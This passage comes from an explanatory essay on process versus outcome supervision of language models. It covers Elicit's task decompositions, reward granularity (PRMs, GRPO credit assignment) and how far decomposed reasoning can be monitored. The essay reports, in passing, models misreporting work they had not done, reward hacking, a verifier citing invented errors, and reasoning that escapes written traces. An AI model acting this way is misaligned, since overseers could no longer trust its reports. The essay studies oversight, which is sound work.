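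The traces in ICE showed that nearly all of the improvement came from the second line of inquiry. Whenever the model identified a likely placebo in the first line, it also concluded that participants might be able to tell the difference, so that line returned "unclear". In one published example, a trial compared the antibiotic azithromycin with a placebo in an identical bottle. The model was given this description but still answered that participants could tell the difference. The program reached the right answer anyway, because its rule accepts a "yes" from one line of inquiry when the other is unclear. As in Solution B of the baker's problem, a wrong step came before a right answer, and here the separate steps let the developers see the mistake.

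A much simpler program, which searched for words such as "placebo" and "open-label" and used no language model, did almost as well on this question, getting 45 of the 48 right. When describing the placebo, it got only 2 of 20 right, compared with 5 for the original method and 13 for the decomposition. The evidence that decomposition helped is therefore stronger for describing placebos than for detecting them, though it comes from only 20 trials.

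In the second study, the main weakness was again the choice of paragraph. On the question of how well participants had kept to the treatment, the original method made 64 mistakes. In 51 of them it reported that the paper did not mention the subject when it did, and every one of these came from picking the wrong paragraph. Reppert and colleagues replaced the ranking model with text-davinci-002. For each paragraph, they measured how likely the model found the statement that the excerpt did not mention the answer. If this statement has t tokens, x₁ to xₜ, the score is

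exp[(1/t) × Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)]

which is the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gives to each token. With just two tokens, at probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, the score would be √0.36 = 0.6. A low score suggests that the paragraph does contain the answer.

This change raised accuracy from 53% to 61%, and adding expert examples to the answering step raised it to 70%. The best version had only two steps, choosing paragraphs and answering from them. When the researchers added a third step that reconsidered the chosen paragraphs, without using the expert examples, accuracy fell from 61% to 54%. So splitting the task into more steps did not reliably help. Part of the improvement came from using a more powerful model for one step, and the developers knew where to use it because they could see which step was failing.

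The same two-step program also worked on questions about language-processing papers, although it was not designed for them. Accuracy rose from 38% to 69% once the program had examples from the new questions, which suggests that the improvements were not limited to medical trials.

The experiments are a limited test of Ought's case for using process-based systems on tasks whose results nobody can observe, because the developers always knew the right answer. Two outside workers drafted each medical answer, and an Ought employee produced the final version. The developers used these answers to find failures and compare versions of the system, so final accuracy guided its design. Accuracy had much less influence than in end-to-end training, because a person had to understand and choose each change. But the experiments cannot show whether the developers would have found good steps for a task with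 no known answers, such as a forty-year forecast.

The other limit is that the language model of the time, text-davinci-002, could handle only 4,096 tokens, including its reply, which was often too few for a whole paper. When Reppert and colleagues gave the model as much of the paper as would fit, it got 69% on detecting placebos and 30% on describing them, close to the original method. They reported that their decompositions helped mostly by getting the model to use long texts better. A model that can read the whole paper needs less of this help. They wrote that process supervision was ahead because language models were still weak, and that outcome-based training would eventually "crush" its performance unless developers had better tools for process supervision.

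### Elicit as a company

In September of that year, Ought (2023) announced that it had sold its intellectual property to a new company, also called Elicit, and transferred most of its staff there. Christiano was one of the three board members who made the decision. Elicit became a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company with a stated public purpose) and raised $9 million. Ought kept a stake in it and expected to do very little for the next few years. Elicit reported that, by the time of the announcement, more than 200,000 researchers were using the product each month.

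Elicit at first kept the original definition. In October 2023, it described its product as built with process supervision, repeated the 2022 wording about understandable task decompositions, and bet that such systems would come to dominate. It also wanted the product's reasoning to be systematic, by which it meant following a deliberate plan that reaches good answers "by construction, not by accident".

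By January 2025, DeepSeek and OpenAI had shown how much reinforcement learning could improve a model's reasoning. Elicit's *Against RL*, published that month, predicted that reinforcement learning would have many more successes but would be a poor basis for highly capable systems, partly because models trained this way learn little from each example. When a new feature of Elicit fails, the team can learn a great deal from that one case by investigating whether the cause was poor design, slow performance or lack of demand. Reinforcement learning would turn the same failure into only a small adjustment. Elicit also expected it to make reasoning less readable and to encourage reward hacking. The company wanted systems to reflect deliberately on what each piece of evidence should change, but it had not worked out how to build them and guessed that this would require significantly rethinking how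 people train and use language models.

Elicit began rebuilding its own product in March or April 2025, Byun says in The Cognitive Revolution's *Radically Better Reasoning*, a podcast interview from June 2026. Until then, Elicit had taken users through a fixed sequence of searching, screening papers, extracting data and writing. Now an AI agent decides what the task needs and writes a short program in a language that Elicit designed for this. The program might screen every paper, then extract data from those that pass. Elicit's software runs the program as written, calling other models for the individual steps. According to Byun, document 9,999 in a set of 10,000 gets the same treatment as document 5.

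This is the version of factored cognition in which the system splits the task as it goes. It ensures that each step takes place, but a model can still give a wrong answer within a step. To illustrate the benefit, Stuhlmüller informally tested Claude, ChatGPT and Elicit by asking them to analyse about 100 papers on the toxicity of a type of cancer drug, then asking how many they had read. By his account, Claude and ChatGPT replied that they had not done the analysis. He attributed this failure to training on outputs, since a reader who looked only at the report would not have noticed it. He was comparing a product he sells with its rivals, and he gave no figures.

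Stuhlmüller had a better general reason for caring about steps, which was that some answers are hard to check by themselves. A program can be checked by running tests, but if a system reports that no paper refutes a claim, the only evidence for that answer is how the system searched.

Both founders had nevertheless become less attached to inspecting every step. Byun recalled that, in the work on ICE, reading a long trace from beginning to end had been an inefficient way to find mistakes. She preferred separate checks, such as whether a conclusion changes sensibly when one of the inputs does. Stuhlmüller wanted systems to give evidence of sound reasoning along with the answer, as a mathematical proof does, so that people could check the reasoning without having supervised it. He thought it was still an open question whether to pursue better checks on outputs or on the process. Their views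 on this were now closer to those of the commenter who doubted that complicated processes were easier to supervise.

### What outside tests found

Lau and Golder (2025), in *Comparison of Elicit AI and Traditional Literature Searching in Evidence Syntheses*, tested the older fixed sequence in February and March 2025. They gave Elicit the questions behind four published reviews and compared the studies it included with those that belonged in each review. On average, Elicit found 39.5% of the relevant studies, while the original searches had found 94.5%. Of the studies Elicit included, 41.8% were relevant, compared with 7.55% of the records the original reviewers had to screen. Elicit also found 11 relevant studies the reviewers had missed.

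Elicit first selected the 500 papers it ranked as most relevant and then screened them. Across the four reviews, it missed 125 of the studies that the original reviewers had included, and it lost 91 of these before screening began. At least 76 of the 91 were in the database it searched. Screening also made mistakes. It let through nine papers from before 2015 in a review that explicitly excluded them, and it rejected another study that met every criterion because the study scored exactly 4.8 and the cutoff required a higher score. A spreadsheet showed how each paper did on each criterion, so the researchers could see these errors and could have corrected them. They could not see how Elicit chose its 500 papers, and they found that step less transparent and less reproducible than an ordinary database search.

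So most of the losses happened in the step that was hardest to inspect. A system can have readable steps and still depend on one that nobody can check, and then users can learn little about what is missing, even from good screening tables. In October 2025, Elicit added keyword searches to this part of the product, which people can read and repeat, and in May 2026 it described its systematic reviews as "auditable at every step".

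Other researchers have tested how well Elicit extracts data from papers, with widely varying results. *Using Artificial Intelligence Tools as Second Reviewers for Data Extraction* reports that it found all the relevant data in 80 of 90 cases. In *Evaluation of AI Tools Versus the PRISMA Method for Literature Search*, a study of reviews about glaucoma, Elicit was fully accurate in only 51.4% of cases, compared with 60.3% for ChatPDF. Bianchi, Hirt and colleagues, in *Data Extractions Using a Large Language Model (Elicit) and Human Reviewers*, found that half of Elicit's extractions matched or added to what a human reviewer had recorded, and the other half matched only partly or differed. These studies used different papers and standards, and they tested Elicit as a finished product. None compared the same language model with and without Elicit's steps, which would be necessary to tell how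 much the process contributes.

Outsiders would struggle to make such a comparison because they do not choose the models. *Effects of Low-Carbohydrate and Ketogenic Diets on Anaerobic Performance in Competitive Athletes*, a 2026 review that used Elicit in the autumn of 2025, notes that the platform selected a model for each task and that the researchers could not fix or override the choice. The choice affects the results. In December 2025, Elicit reported that Claude Opus 4.5 extracted data and wrote reports better than three other leading models, and hallucinated less. Better results from Elicit since 2023 could therefore come from better steps, better models or both.

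Elicit also does not supervise how those models learn. In the 2026 interview with The Cognitive Revolution, Stuhlmüller said that they are all trained on outcomes, and that Elicit still does some fine-tuning, mainly to make large jobs efficient. That puts the product close to Drexler's collection of services on Ought's spectrum, where each part has a clear role but is trained on outcomes.

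## How finely can a reward be divided, from the final answer down to single tokens?

A developer training a language model can attach a reward to a final answer, a whole solution, an exchange with a tool, a line of its written reasoning or a single token. Many machine-learning papers treat this choice of unit as the difference between outcome and process supervision.

### Five places to attach a reward

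The coarsest kind of reward depends only on the final answer. A program compares the model's answer â with the reference answer a* and gives

R = 1 if â = a*, and R = 0 otherwise.

DeepSeek used a check of this kind to train R1-Zero.

A grader can instead read the whole solution and give it a single mark, R(x, y), where x is the problem and y is everything the model wrote. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to mark mathematical proofs this way. This grader gives 1 to a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 to one with sound overall logic but minor errors or missing details, and 0 to one with a fatal error or gap.

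An agent's reward can be divided by turn. *Reinforcing Multi-Turn Reasoning in LLM Agents via Fine-Grained Reward Structure* (Wei, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) defines a turn as what the model writes plus any reply from its environment, such as search results. Turn k gets a reward R(sₖ, aₖ), where sₖ is the conversation so far and aₖ is the turn. The reward can come from tool feedback, such as whether a search ran properly, or from another language model acting as judge.

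A process reward model (PRM) scores each reasoning step. The score for step j, r(x, y₁…yⱼ₋₁, yⱼ), is based on that step and everything before it. Uesato and colleagues trained their PRM on human labels.

Nobody could mark every token by hand, so a network or a formula has to supply token scores. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, compare two versions of a language model:

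rₜ = β log [π(yₜ | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁) / π_ref(yₜ | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁)]

Here π_ref is the probability the model gave token yₜ before training on solutions with right and wrong answers, π is the probability it gives afterwards, and β sets the scale. Suppose this training raises the probability of 24 after "4×6=" from 0.4 to 0.8 and lowers the probability of 26 from 0.2 to 0.1. Then 24 scores β log 2, or about 0.69β, and 26 scores about −0.69β.

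The table applies each kind of reward to the baker's problem, where the correct working was 4×6=24 and 24−15=9. For the turn rewards, the model has to use a calculator to multiply. It gets 0.2 for a calculator call that works and 1 for the right final answer.

| Unit | Source of the score | Solution A (24, then 9) | Solution B (26, then 9) | Solution C (24, then 8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer | a program | 1 | 1 | 0 |
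| Whole solution | a trained verifier | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Turn | the calculator, then a program | 0.2, 1 | 0.2, 1 | 0.2, 0 |
| Step | people, or a PRM | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Token after "4×6=" | a comparison of two models | 0.69β | −0.69β | 0.69β |

Mathematicians could disagree about the whole-solution marks for B and C. Here C loses half a mark for one slip, and B gets nothing because both its lines are false. The turn rewards are the same for A and B. If the model copies the calculator's 24 as 26 and still answers 9, it gets full marks, because the turn rewards depend only on whether the calculator ran and whether the answer was right.

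### Where does a step end?

Uesato and colleagues counted each line as a step, which suits short solutions with about one calculation per line. Reasoning models write much longer traces, in which they try an idea, re-examine it and start again. *Beyond the First Error* (2025) points out that the common practice of splitting at double line breaks separates connected thoughts and produces so many pieces that labelling takes much more work. The researchers instead removed the line breaks and had a language model divide the text by meaning.

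*AdaptiveStep* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) starts a new step where the model is less confident about the next word. After writing "4×6", a model may be almost certain that "=" comes next but less sure about the number after it, so a new step could start at the number. The paper reports that this made a process reward model over 30% cheaper to build than existing open-source ones.

Agents have more obvious boundaries, because each tool call interrupts the text and returns something new for the model to respond to. But researchers use "step" differently for agents. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of methods for assigning credit to parts of a trajectory, uses it for a complete response or tool call and calls a single reasoning step a "segment". A "step-level reward" could therefore cover one line of arithmetic, or several paragraphs and a web search.

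The choice of unit affects the scores. If Solution C put both calculations on one line, that line would get 0, and the correct multiplication would get no credit. If a reward adds up correct steps, a model can also earn more by writing the same argument in more lines. *The Critical Horizon* (Emadi, 2026) gives an example of how such a sum can mislead. If a process has 100 independent steps and each is right 99% of the time, an attempt gets 99 steps right on average. But only about 37% of attempts (0.99¹⁰⁰) get every step right, and one wrong step is enough to invalidate a proof.

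For agents, the unit of reward also determines what the model learns to choose between. *Empowering Multi-Turn Tool-Integrated Agentic Reasoning with Group Turn Policy Optimization* (2025) contrasts training that treats a whole conversation as one action with training that treats each turn as an action. When each turn is an action, the model learns what to do next given the replies it has received.

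### How often, how much and where

Researchers call rewards dense if a model gets many of them and sparse if it gets few. The terms can refer to three properties: how often the model gets a score, how much information the scores carry beyond the final result, and how training spreads the scores over the tokens.

More frequent rewards don't necessarily carry more information. Uesato and colleagues' outcome reward model (ORM) scores every step, as a PRM does, but in training, all ten steps of a ten-step solution get the same label, based only on whether the final answer is correct.

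The trained ORM can still tell good steps from bad ones because it learns from many solutions, which in Uesato and colleagues' work meant 96 attempts at each problem. Solution B trains the ORM to treat 4×6=26 as "correct", but most solutions containing that line will end in a wrong answer and train it to do the opposite. Its predictions agreed more closely with people's labels for the steps than with the final-answer labels it had learned from. The researchers cautioned that this might be specific to their dataset of school maths problems.

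Yuan and colleagues get a separate score for each token from the same kind of label. The probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities, and the logarithm of a product is a sum. The score for a whole response,

r(y) = β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)],

is therefore the sum of its token scores. They train the model so that this total separates responses with right answers from those with wrong ones, and the token scores come at no extra cost. They call the result an implicit PRM.

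They also prove what the running total means. After step t, it equals

qₜ = β log E[exp(r(y)/β)],

where E is the average over all the ways the reference model might finish the response. This lies between the ordinary average of the final scores and the highest one, and the score of a step is how much it changes the total. A step scores well if it makes highly scored endings more likely. But those scores are the model's own, so the step scores are only as reliable as its judgement of whole responses.

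Yuan and colleagues trained an implicit PRM on 33,000 maths problems with eight solutions each, then used it to choose the best of up to 64 attempts at new problems. The implicit PRM did better than their reproduction of Math-Shepherd, a method that labels a step by generating several endings from it and counting how many reach the right answer. Collecting those labels and training on them took 38.8 times as much computation as training an ORM. Adding Math-Shepherd's step labels to the implicit PRM did not improve it further. These labels also came from final answers, so the result doesn't show whether labels from people would have helped. PRIME, a later method described in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), uses implicit scores as rewards in reinforcement learning and keeps updating them from final answers alone.

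### How GRPO spreads one reward

Training also has to turn rewards into changes in the probabilities of tokens. A widely used method is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The model writes a group of solutions to the same problem, and the reward Rᵢ of each solution becomes an advantage:

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

Every token in the solution gets this same advantage. Training makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. If the baker's solutions A, B and C are the whole group, with rewards of 1, 1 and 0, the mean is 0.67 and the standard deviation is 0.47. Every token in A and B then gets +0.71, and every token in C gets −1.41.

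*DeepSeekMath* also describes a process version of GRPO. A PRM scores every step, and GRPO normalizes all the step scores in the group together. A token's advantage is the sum of the normalized scores from its own step to the end, so here too, later steps affect the credit for earlier ones.

| | Outcome version, every token | Process version, first line | Process version, second line |
|---|---|---|---|
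| Solution A | +0.71 | +2 | +1 |
| Solution B | +0.71 | −2 | −1 |
| Solution C | −1.41 | 0 | −1 |

The outcome version encourages both of B's false lines, and the process version discourages them.

But if several solutions start the same way, the outcome version does more than copy a number. If each number and symbol is one token, A and C are identical until their last token, so training pushes the 24 up by 0.71 because of A and down by 1.41 because of C, for a total of −0.71. Training would do the same if a PRM had given the 24 a score of 0.5, the average reward of A and C. Since 0.5 is below the group's average of 0.67, the correct multiplication becomes less likely. The wrong 26 becomes more likely because it appears only in B, which happened to reach the right answer. In a larger group, more solutions with 26 would probably fail and reverse this.

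Sullivan and Koller (2025), in *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model*, prove that this equivalence holds in general. Each shared beginning acts as a step, and its score is the average final reward of the solutions that share it. The proof's two main assumptions are that GRPO averages its loss over all the tokens in the group, instead of first averaging within each solution, and that it updates the model once per batch. If no two solutions started alike, the hidden PRM would be the same as an ORM. But when Sullivan and Koller trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model, its solutions often shared beginnings. GRPO can therefore give different parts of a solution different credit, although all the information comes from final answers.

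### Does finer spreading help?

Wei and colleagues changed where rewards went while keeping their total the same. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a model with about 7 billion parameters, to search Wikipedia in one turn and answer a trivia question in the next. One version was rewarded only for the final answer. A second was also rewarded for using the search tool, but GRPO added all the rewards into one number for the whole trajectory. A third, multi-turn GRPO, used the same rewards but kept those for the search turn separate.

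| Reward | Exactly correct answers |
|---|---|
| Final answer only | 0% |
| Search and answer rewards, added together | 33.5% |
| Search and answer rewards, kept separate | 50.1% |

With only the final-answer reward, the model stopped using the search tool successfully. The rise from 0% to 33.5% came from extra information, and the further rise to 50.1% came from using that information differently. Where the rewards are placed may not explain all of the second rise, because multi-turn GRPO also normalizes the search and answer rewards separately, which changes their relative weights. Multi-turn GRPO also takes a lot of compute because it tries several continuations at every turn. With 8 attempts per turn and 5 turns, it needs 8⁴ = 4,096 trajectories per question.

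*When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) uses the same name, multi-turn GRPO, for a method that adds no turn rewards. The method repeats the final reward once for each turn before averaging. If one attempt succeeds in three turns and another fails in one, the average is 0.75 instead of 0.5. This changes the size of the advantages, but every token in an attempt still gets the same advantage.

Dividing a reward more finely can make training worse. *ProCredit* (2026) compares ways of using a signal that measures an agent's progress through a task. One version gives each turn's reward to the whole turn. Another adds no new feedback but spreads the reward over the turn's tokens, so that each token gets credit only for the part of the reward still to come in that turn. Compared with the whole-turn version, the token version's task completion rate was 8.3 percentage points lower with a 4-billion-parameter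 model and 3.6 points lower with a 9-billion one. There was no difference at 35 billion.

*How Much, Then Where* (2026) separates the problem of how much credit an action deserves from the problem of how to distribute that credit over the action's tokens. Mistakes in the distribution can change the total credit the action receives. If training averages over all tokens, an action that takes 200 tokens has ten times as much influence as one that takes 20, even when both have earned the same credit.

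A method that redistributes a reward can also add new information. In *DeltaTTG*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained a model on recordings of other agents to predict how many more tokens an agent must write to finish its task. If an action lowers the estimate from 900 to 600, it counts as 300 tokens of progress and gets a larger share of the credit for a success. The reward still depends only on whether the task succeeded, but how it is divided among the actions depends partly on what the model learned from the recordings. Average scores across three sets of tasks were 5.7 points higher than with ordinary GRPO for Qwen3-4B and 7.2 points higher for Llama-3.1-8B.

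### One grade for a whole proof

Judging reasoning does not require a separate reward for each step. Final answers are little use for training a model to prove theorems, because the problem usually states the conclusion and the work lies in getting there. Shao and colleagues collected 17,503 competition problems that required proofs and had mathematicians grade a sample of a model's attempts. They trained a verifier to list the problems in a proof and then grade it, with a reward of

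1 − |verifier's grade − mathematician's grade|.

This created a new version of the problem with Solution B. The verifier could get full marks for giving a flawed proof the right grade, even if it had invented the errors it cited. Shao and colleagues trained a second model to check whether the errors were real and justified the grade, and they multiplied its score into the verifier's reward. The average quality of the verifier's criticisms, as assessed by the second model, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its grades remained equally accurate.

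The verifier's grades then trained the model that writes proofs. That model also has to assess its own work, and its reward, if it uses the required format, is

0.76 × grade of the proof + 0.24 × quality of the self-assessment.

The self-assessment scores well if its grade matches the verifier's and the errors it lists are real. When the verifier gives a proof 0, the model earns 0.24 if it also gave the proof 0 and described its faults accurately, but nothing if it rated the proof perfect. GRPO spreads the result over every token, as it would a final-answer reward. The finished system, which also wrote and checked many candidate proofs for each problem, solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition where the best human score was 90.

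Granularity alone therefore cannot define process supervision, because a single grade can depend on every line of a proof and a score for every token can come entirely from final answers. Definitions based only on the number of scores give odd results. Sullivan and Koller define a PRM as any function that divides a trajectory into steps and gives each a reward, which makes an ORM a PRM with one step. *FreePRM* (2025) trains a *process* reward model starting from the same labels that Uesato and colleagues used for their *outcome* reward model, with every step labelled correct if the final answer is right and incorrect if it is wrong. FreePRM adds a third option for steps it cannot classify confidently, so the labels need not all count equally.

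### Labels every k steps

Granularity is more useful for comparing methods when every label means the same thing. Emadi, who applies the same theory to factory inspections and AI reasoning, does this with k-step supervision. A process has H steps, numbered from 0 to H−1, and each step is either valid or invalid. The learner sees whole trajectories and their final results, plus labels for steps k, 2k, 3k and so on:

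(trajectory, rₖ, r₂ₖ, r₃ₖ, …, R)

In a 12-step solution with k=4, steps 4 and 8 have labels. With k=12 or more, only the final result has a label, which is outcome supervision. With k=1, every step has a label except step 0, which the definition leaves out by convention. This is almost full process supervision for a long solution, but in the baker's problem the multiplication would have no label.

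Emadi's main theorem explains why outcome labels may not be enough. Suppose good and bad versions of step t lead to different situations, and Δ² measures how different they are. Each later step can make the situations more alike. If at most a fraction η of the difference survives each step, at most η^(H−t) × Δ² remains in the final results. To tell the versions apart with a total error of at most ε, a learner needs at least

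n = (1−ε)² / (η^(H−t) × Δ²)

results, as long as the difference that remains is small. With η=0.9 and Δ²=0.1, a million results are enough to assess steps up to about 110 from the end. With η=0.7, the limit is about 32. Emadi calls this limit the critical horizon.

The theorem assumes that we can summarize an unfinished solution by its content, such as the facts it has established, and that this summary contains everything relevant to what happens next. The good and bad versions must differ only at step t, with the same rules governing all later steps. The final result must be a success or failure that depends only on the last state, and η must be below 1. The condition on η can fail in simple arithmetic. If every wrong multiplication led to a wrong answer and every right one to a right answer, a learner could detect the mistake from the result however many steps came between. The bound also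 covers only what a learner can infer from final results, so it doesn't apply to a model that can already recognize a bad step by reading it.

Checks along the way shorten the distance. If three checks divide 100 steps evenly, no step is more than 25 steps from the next check or the end. Emadi proves that when η is the same throughout, even spacing is best for the step that is hardest to assess. But these checks have to examine the state of the work so far, because a label that only marks whether step 50 was valid might not reveal a mistake at step 30.

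### Mixing step and outcome rewards

Developers can also combine rewards for steps and outcomes. Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters, on school maths problems. A program compared the calculation in each step with a reference solution, and the reward was

R = λ × (correct steps / all steps) + (1−λ) × (1 if the answer is right, otherwise 0).

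With λ=0.5, Solution C would get 0.25, because half its steps are correct and its answer is wrong. Solutions more than 1.5 times as long as the reference also had their reward reduced.

| Weight of the step reward, λ | Correct answers on 1,319 test problems |
|---|---|
| 1 (steps only) | 63.7% |
| 0.9 | 61.1% |
| 0.5 | 57.4% |
| 0.1 | 49.3% |
| 0 (answer only) | 53.8% |
| No training | 33.1% |

Giving the steps more weight generally led to more correct answers, but a weight of 0.1 led to fewer than a weight of zero. Palandye and colleagues suggest that the two rewards conflicted at 0.1.

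On a sample of 45 questions, 22% of the steps-only model's solutions were logically valid throughout, compared with 40% for the answer-only model and 56% before training. The mix with λ=0.9 did best, at 60%. Yet according to the paper's abstract, steps-only training produced more valid steps than answer-only training. One explanation for the steps-only model's low figure is that the step reward checks whether calculations match the reference, not whether each follows from the last. That model also wrote much longer solutions, which sometimes repeated steps or contradicted themselves.

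Despite its title, this experiment varied only what the reward measured, not how finely training divided it. Even with λ=1, each solution got one number, and GRPO gave every token in the solution the same advantage. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) varied the balance between advantages for whole trajectories and for single steps, using a 1.5-billion-parameter agent on simulated household tasks. The agent's success rate was 85.9% with whole-trajectory advantages alone, 84.6% with step advantages alone, and 93.1% with an equal mixture.

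The best weight for a step reward also differs between studies. In *SCRIBE* (2026), which trained the larger Qwen3-4B to reason and use tools, a weight of 0.3 worked best. With that weight, the model scored 63.3% on the 2025 AIME, a difficult maths competition, compared with 51.7% at 0.5 and 33.4% at 0.7. Palandye and colleagues used different tasks and step rewards, so model size may not explain the difference between the two results.

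*VeriGate* uses step scores only when outcomes provide nothing to learn from. If all the solutions in a GRPO group get the same reward, every advantage is zero. For a model that solves a problem with probability p and makes G attempts, the chance of this is

p^G + (1−p)^G.

If a model has a p = 0.05 chance of solving a problem on each of G = 8 independent attempts, the chance that all of them fail is about 66%. In the VeriGate experiments, a 1.5-billion-parameter model failed every attempt on 45.6% of the problems in one training set. When all attempts fail, VeriGate bases each token's credit on a process reward model's scores for that token's step and the steps after it. Otherwise, it uses ordinary GRPO. This raised average accuracy by about 20% for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 12% for a 7-billion-parameter one.

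## Is supervising a task decomposition the same as supervising written reasoning?

A supervisor who grades steps may be grading the results of separate subtasks or the lines of one continuous piece of reasoning. In a task decomposition, each subtask goes to a separate call (one use of a model from input to output), which receives only the text the system passes to it. A reasoning trace comes from a single call, and the model can work things out during that call without writing them down.

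Suppose we split the baker's problem between two calls. The first gets "4 trays of 6 rolls" and returns a number. The second gets only that number and the 15 sales. If the first returns 26, the second should return 11, so the mistake shows up in the answer. In Solution B, a single model wrote 4×6=26 and then 26−15=9. We can't tell from the text whether it made two mistakes that cancelled out or found 9 some other way and wrote the lines to go with it.

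### Summaries of summaries

Wu, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI supervised a large task decomposition in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021). They trained GPT-3 to summarize whole novels, although it could take in only 2,048 tokens at a time. A fixed program cut each book into passages, and the model summarized each one. The program then joined about a dozen summaries at a time for the model to summarize again, and repeated this until one summary covered the book. Each round was meant to shorten the text by a factor of five to ten.

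People wrote example summaries and compared pairs of summaries written by the model. They judged each summary only against the text the model received for that task, even when that text was a set of earlier summaries. In reinforcement learning, each task was a separate episode and no reward passed between tasks, so a passage summary received no extra reward for improving the summary of the book. Judging book summaries directly would have required people to read the books, at more than 50 times the cost per example. Uesato and colleagues class the method as process-based because the supervisor judges each summary and outcome feedback would be too expensive.

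A person with access to all the summaries can trace a fact in the final one back to the original passage. But whatever a summary leaves out is unavailable to later steps. If no passage summary mentions a murder in the original text, the final summary can summarize its input perfectly and still omit it.

A step can also be reasonable given its input but wrong about the book. In *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks the main character for "their hand". The rest of the chapter shows that the request is for a dance, but the model had only the passage and wrote that it was for "her hand in marriage". Wu and colleagues gave later tasks as many earlier summaries as would fit, which added context but could not fully solve the problem. A clue in a mystery may look unimportant until the end, and small signs of growing resentment may each be too minor to include in any chapter summary.

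The researchers tested the system on 40 popular books from 2020, which were too recent for GPT-3 to have memorized. Two people read each book and rated the summaries out of 7. Over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 and over 15% scored 5, but on average they were much worse than human-written summaries. Whole-book summaries also got lower ratings than the summaries at any single stage because mistakes from every stage accumulated, so good ratings for the steps did not guarantee a good final summary.

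### Hiding the question

Each call in the book project knew what kind of answer it had to produce. At DeepMind, Creswell, Shanahan and Higgins (2022), in *Selection-Inference*, went further and hid the question from the part of the system that drew conclusions. At each step, one call gets the question and a list of facts and selects a few of them. A second call gets only the selected facts and infers a new one, which the program adds to the list. If Cₜ is the list at step t, q the question, sₜ the selection and fₜ the new fact, then

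sₜ = Select(Cₜ, q)

fₜ = Infer(sₜ)

Cₜ₊₁ = Cₜ ∪ {fₜ}

The question appears only in the first line. In one example, the question is what color Greg is, and the listed facts include that Greg is a lion, Brian is a lion and Brian is white. The selection call picks the two facts about Brian, and the inference call concludes from them that lions are often white. In the next round, the system combines this rule with the fact that Greg is a lion and answers that Greg is white.

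When the selection model could write freely, it often made up facts. Creswell and colleagues instead had it score the facts already on the list, took the highest-scoring one, and repeated this until the selection was complete. A follow-up, *Faithful Reasoning Using Large Language Models* (2022), also required selections to come from the list. Creswell and colleagues call the resulting trace causal because the inference call receives only the selected facts. A person who finds a wrong inference can correct it and rerun the later steps. The selection call is harder to inspect because it receives the question, so it could guess the answer and choose facts that lead there. A reader would see which facts it chose but not why.

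On ten sets of logic problems, a 7-billion-parameter model got 58.75% right with this method and 41.32% when it wrote a chain of thought in one go. It got 2.94% when it answered directly, but that low score partly reflects strict marking, since it got 57.31% when it could choose from a list of answers.

The researchers also trained the two calls on correct single steps from one set of logic puzzles, which raised accuracy on those puzzles from 57.93% to 78.95%. This version fits both of the 2022 definitions, since it has understandable subtasks and direct supervision of each step. For comparison, they trained the same model to write whole proofs at once. The steps in this whole-proof version matched the reference proofs less well, and the model often put steps in the wrong order, repeated them or added unnecessary ones.

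### One model that can read everything

Supervising a reasoning trace can look much like supervising a task decomposition. In one of Uesato and colleagues' methods, the model proposed 96 versions of the next line, a process reward model picked the best, and the model continued from there for up to 15 lines. The model then learned to imitate the finished solutions. As in the book project, each step was its own episode. But the model had the whole problem and every earlier line when it wrote the next one, so a line did not have to contain everything the following line depended on.

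The model's design forces some of its reasoning into the text. Nearly all leading language models are transformers, which pass each token through a fixed series of layers. The result of a late layer can return to the early layers only if the model writes a token and then reads it back. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, conclude that any long enough chain of reasoning must pass through the written text at some point. They distinguish this necessity from a propensity to think out loud, where a model writes out reasoning for a task it could do without writing.

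On a hard problem, the written reasoning carries information that the model needs. But nobody chooses which information that is, and the model can do other relevant reasoning without writing it down. A task decomposition fixes the points where all information must pass through text, and an overseer knows where those points are.

### The Shins and Paramore

In *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023), Anthropic researchers Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues tested whether this difference affects how far a reader can trust the written steps. They call reasoning faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer. One of their questions is whether the band The Shins formed before Paramore.

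With separate calls, the model first lists the subquestions it needs. In one call, it sees only "When was the band The Shins formed?" and answers 1996. In another, it sees only the same question about Paramore and answers 2004. In a final call, it sees the original question with both subquestions and their answers, and chooses "Yes". In the continuous version, the model writes the same two subquestions and answers in one go and also chooses "Yes", so the published samples look almost identical.

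Suppose the user adds that they think the answer is "No". In the continuous version, the model has read this before it writes the dates, so it might write that The Shins formed in 2006. The separate call about The Shins receives the suggestion only if the model copies it into the subquestion.

| What an overseer may want to check | Separate calls | Continuous trace |
|---|---|---|
| Are the dates right? | Yes, by looking them up | Yes, by looking them up |
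| Does "Yes" follow from the dates? | Yes | Yes |
| Could the user's suggestion have changed a date? | Yes, by reading what the call received | Not from the text |
| Did the model use the dates to choose its answer? | Only by changing a date and rerunning the last call | Only by changing a date and asking for the answer again |
| How did the model arrive at 1996? | No | No |

Separate calls also let the overseer check what could have influenced a step. They do not help with the last two rows. The final call includes the original question, and the model may already contain information about both bands, so the answer need not depend on the dates it is given.

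### What the 2023 comparison measured

Radhakrishnan and colleagues tested three methods on 1,200 multiple-choice questions from four sets, using a model built on the same base as Claude 1.3. The methods were an ordinary chain of thought, subquestions answered in one continuous text, and subquestions answered in separate calls to the model. The second helps separate the effect of writing the reasoning as questions and answers from the effect of isolating each call.

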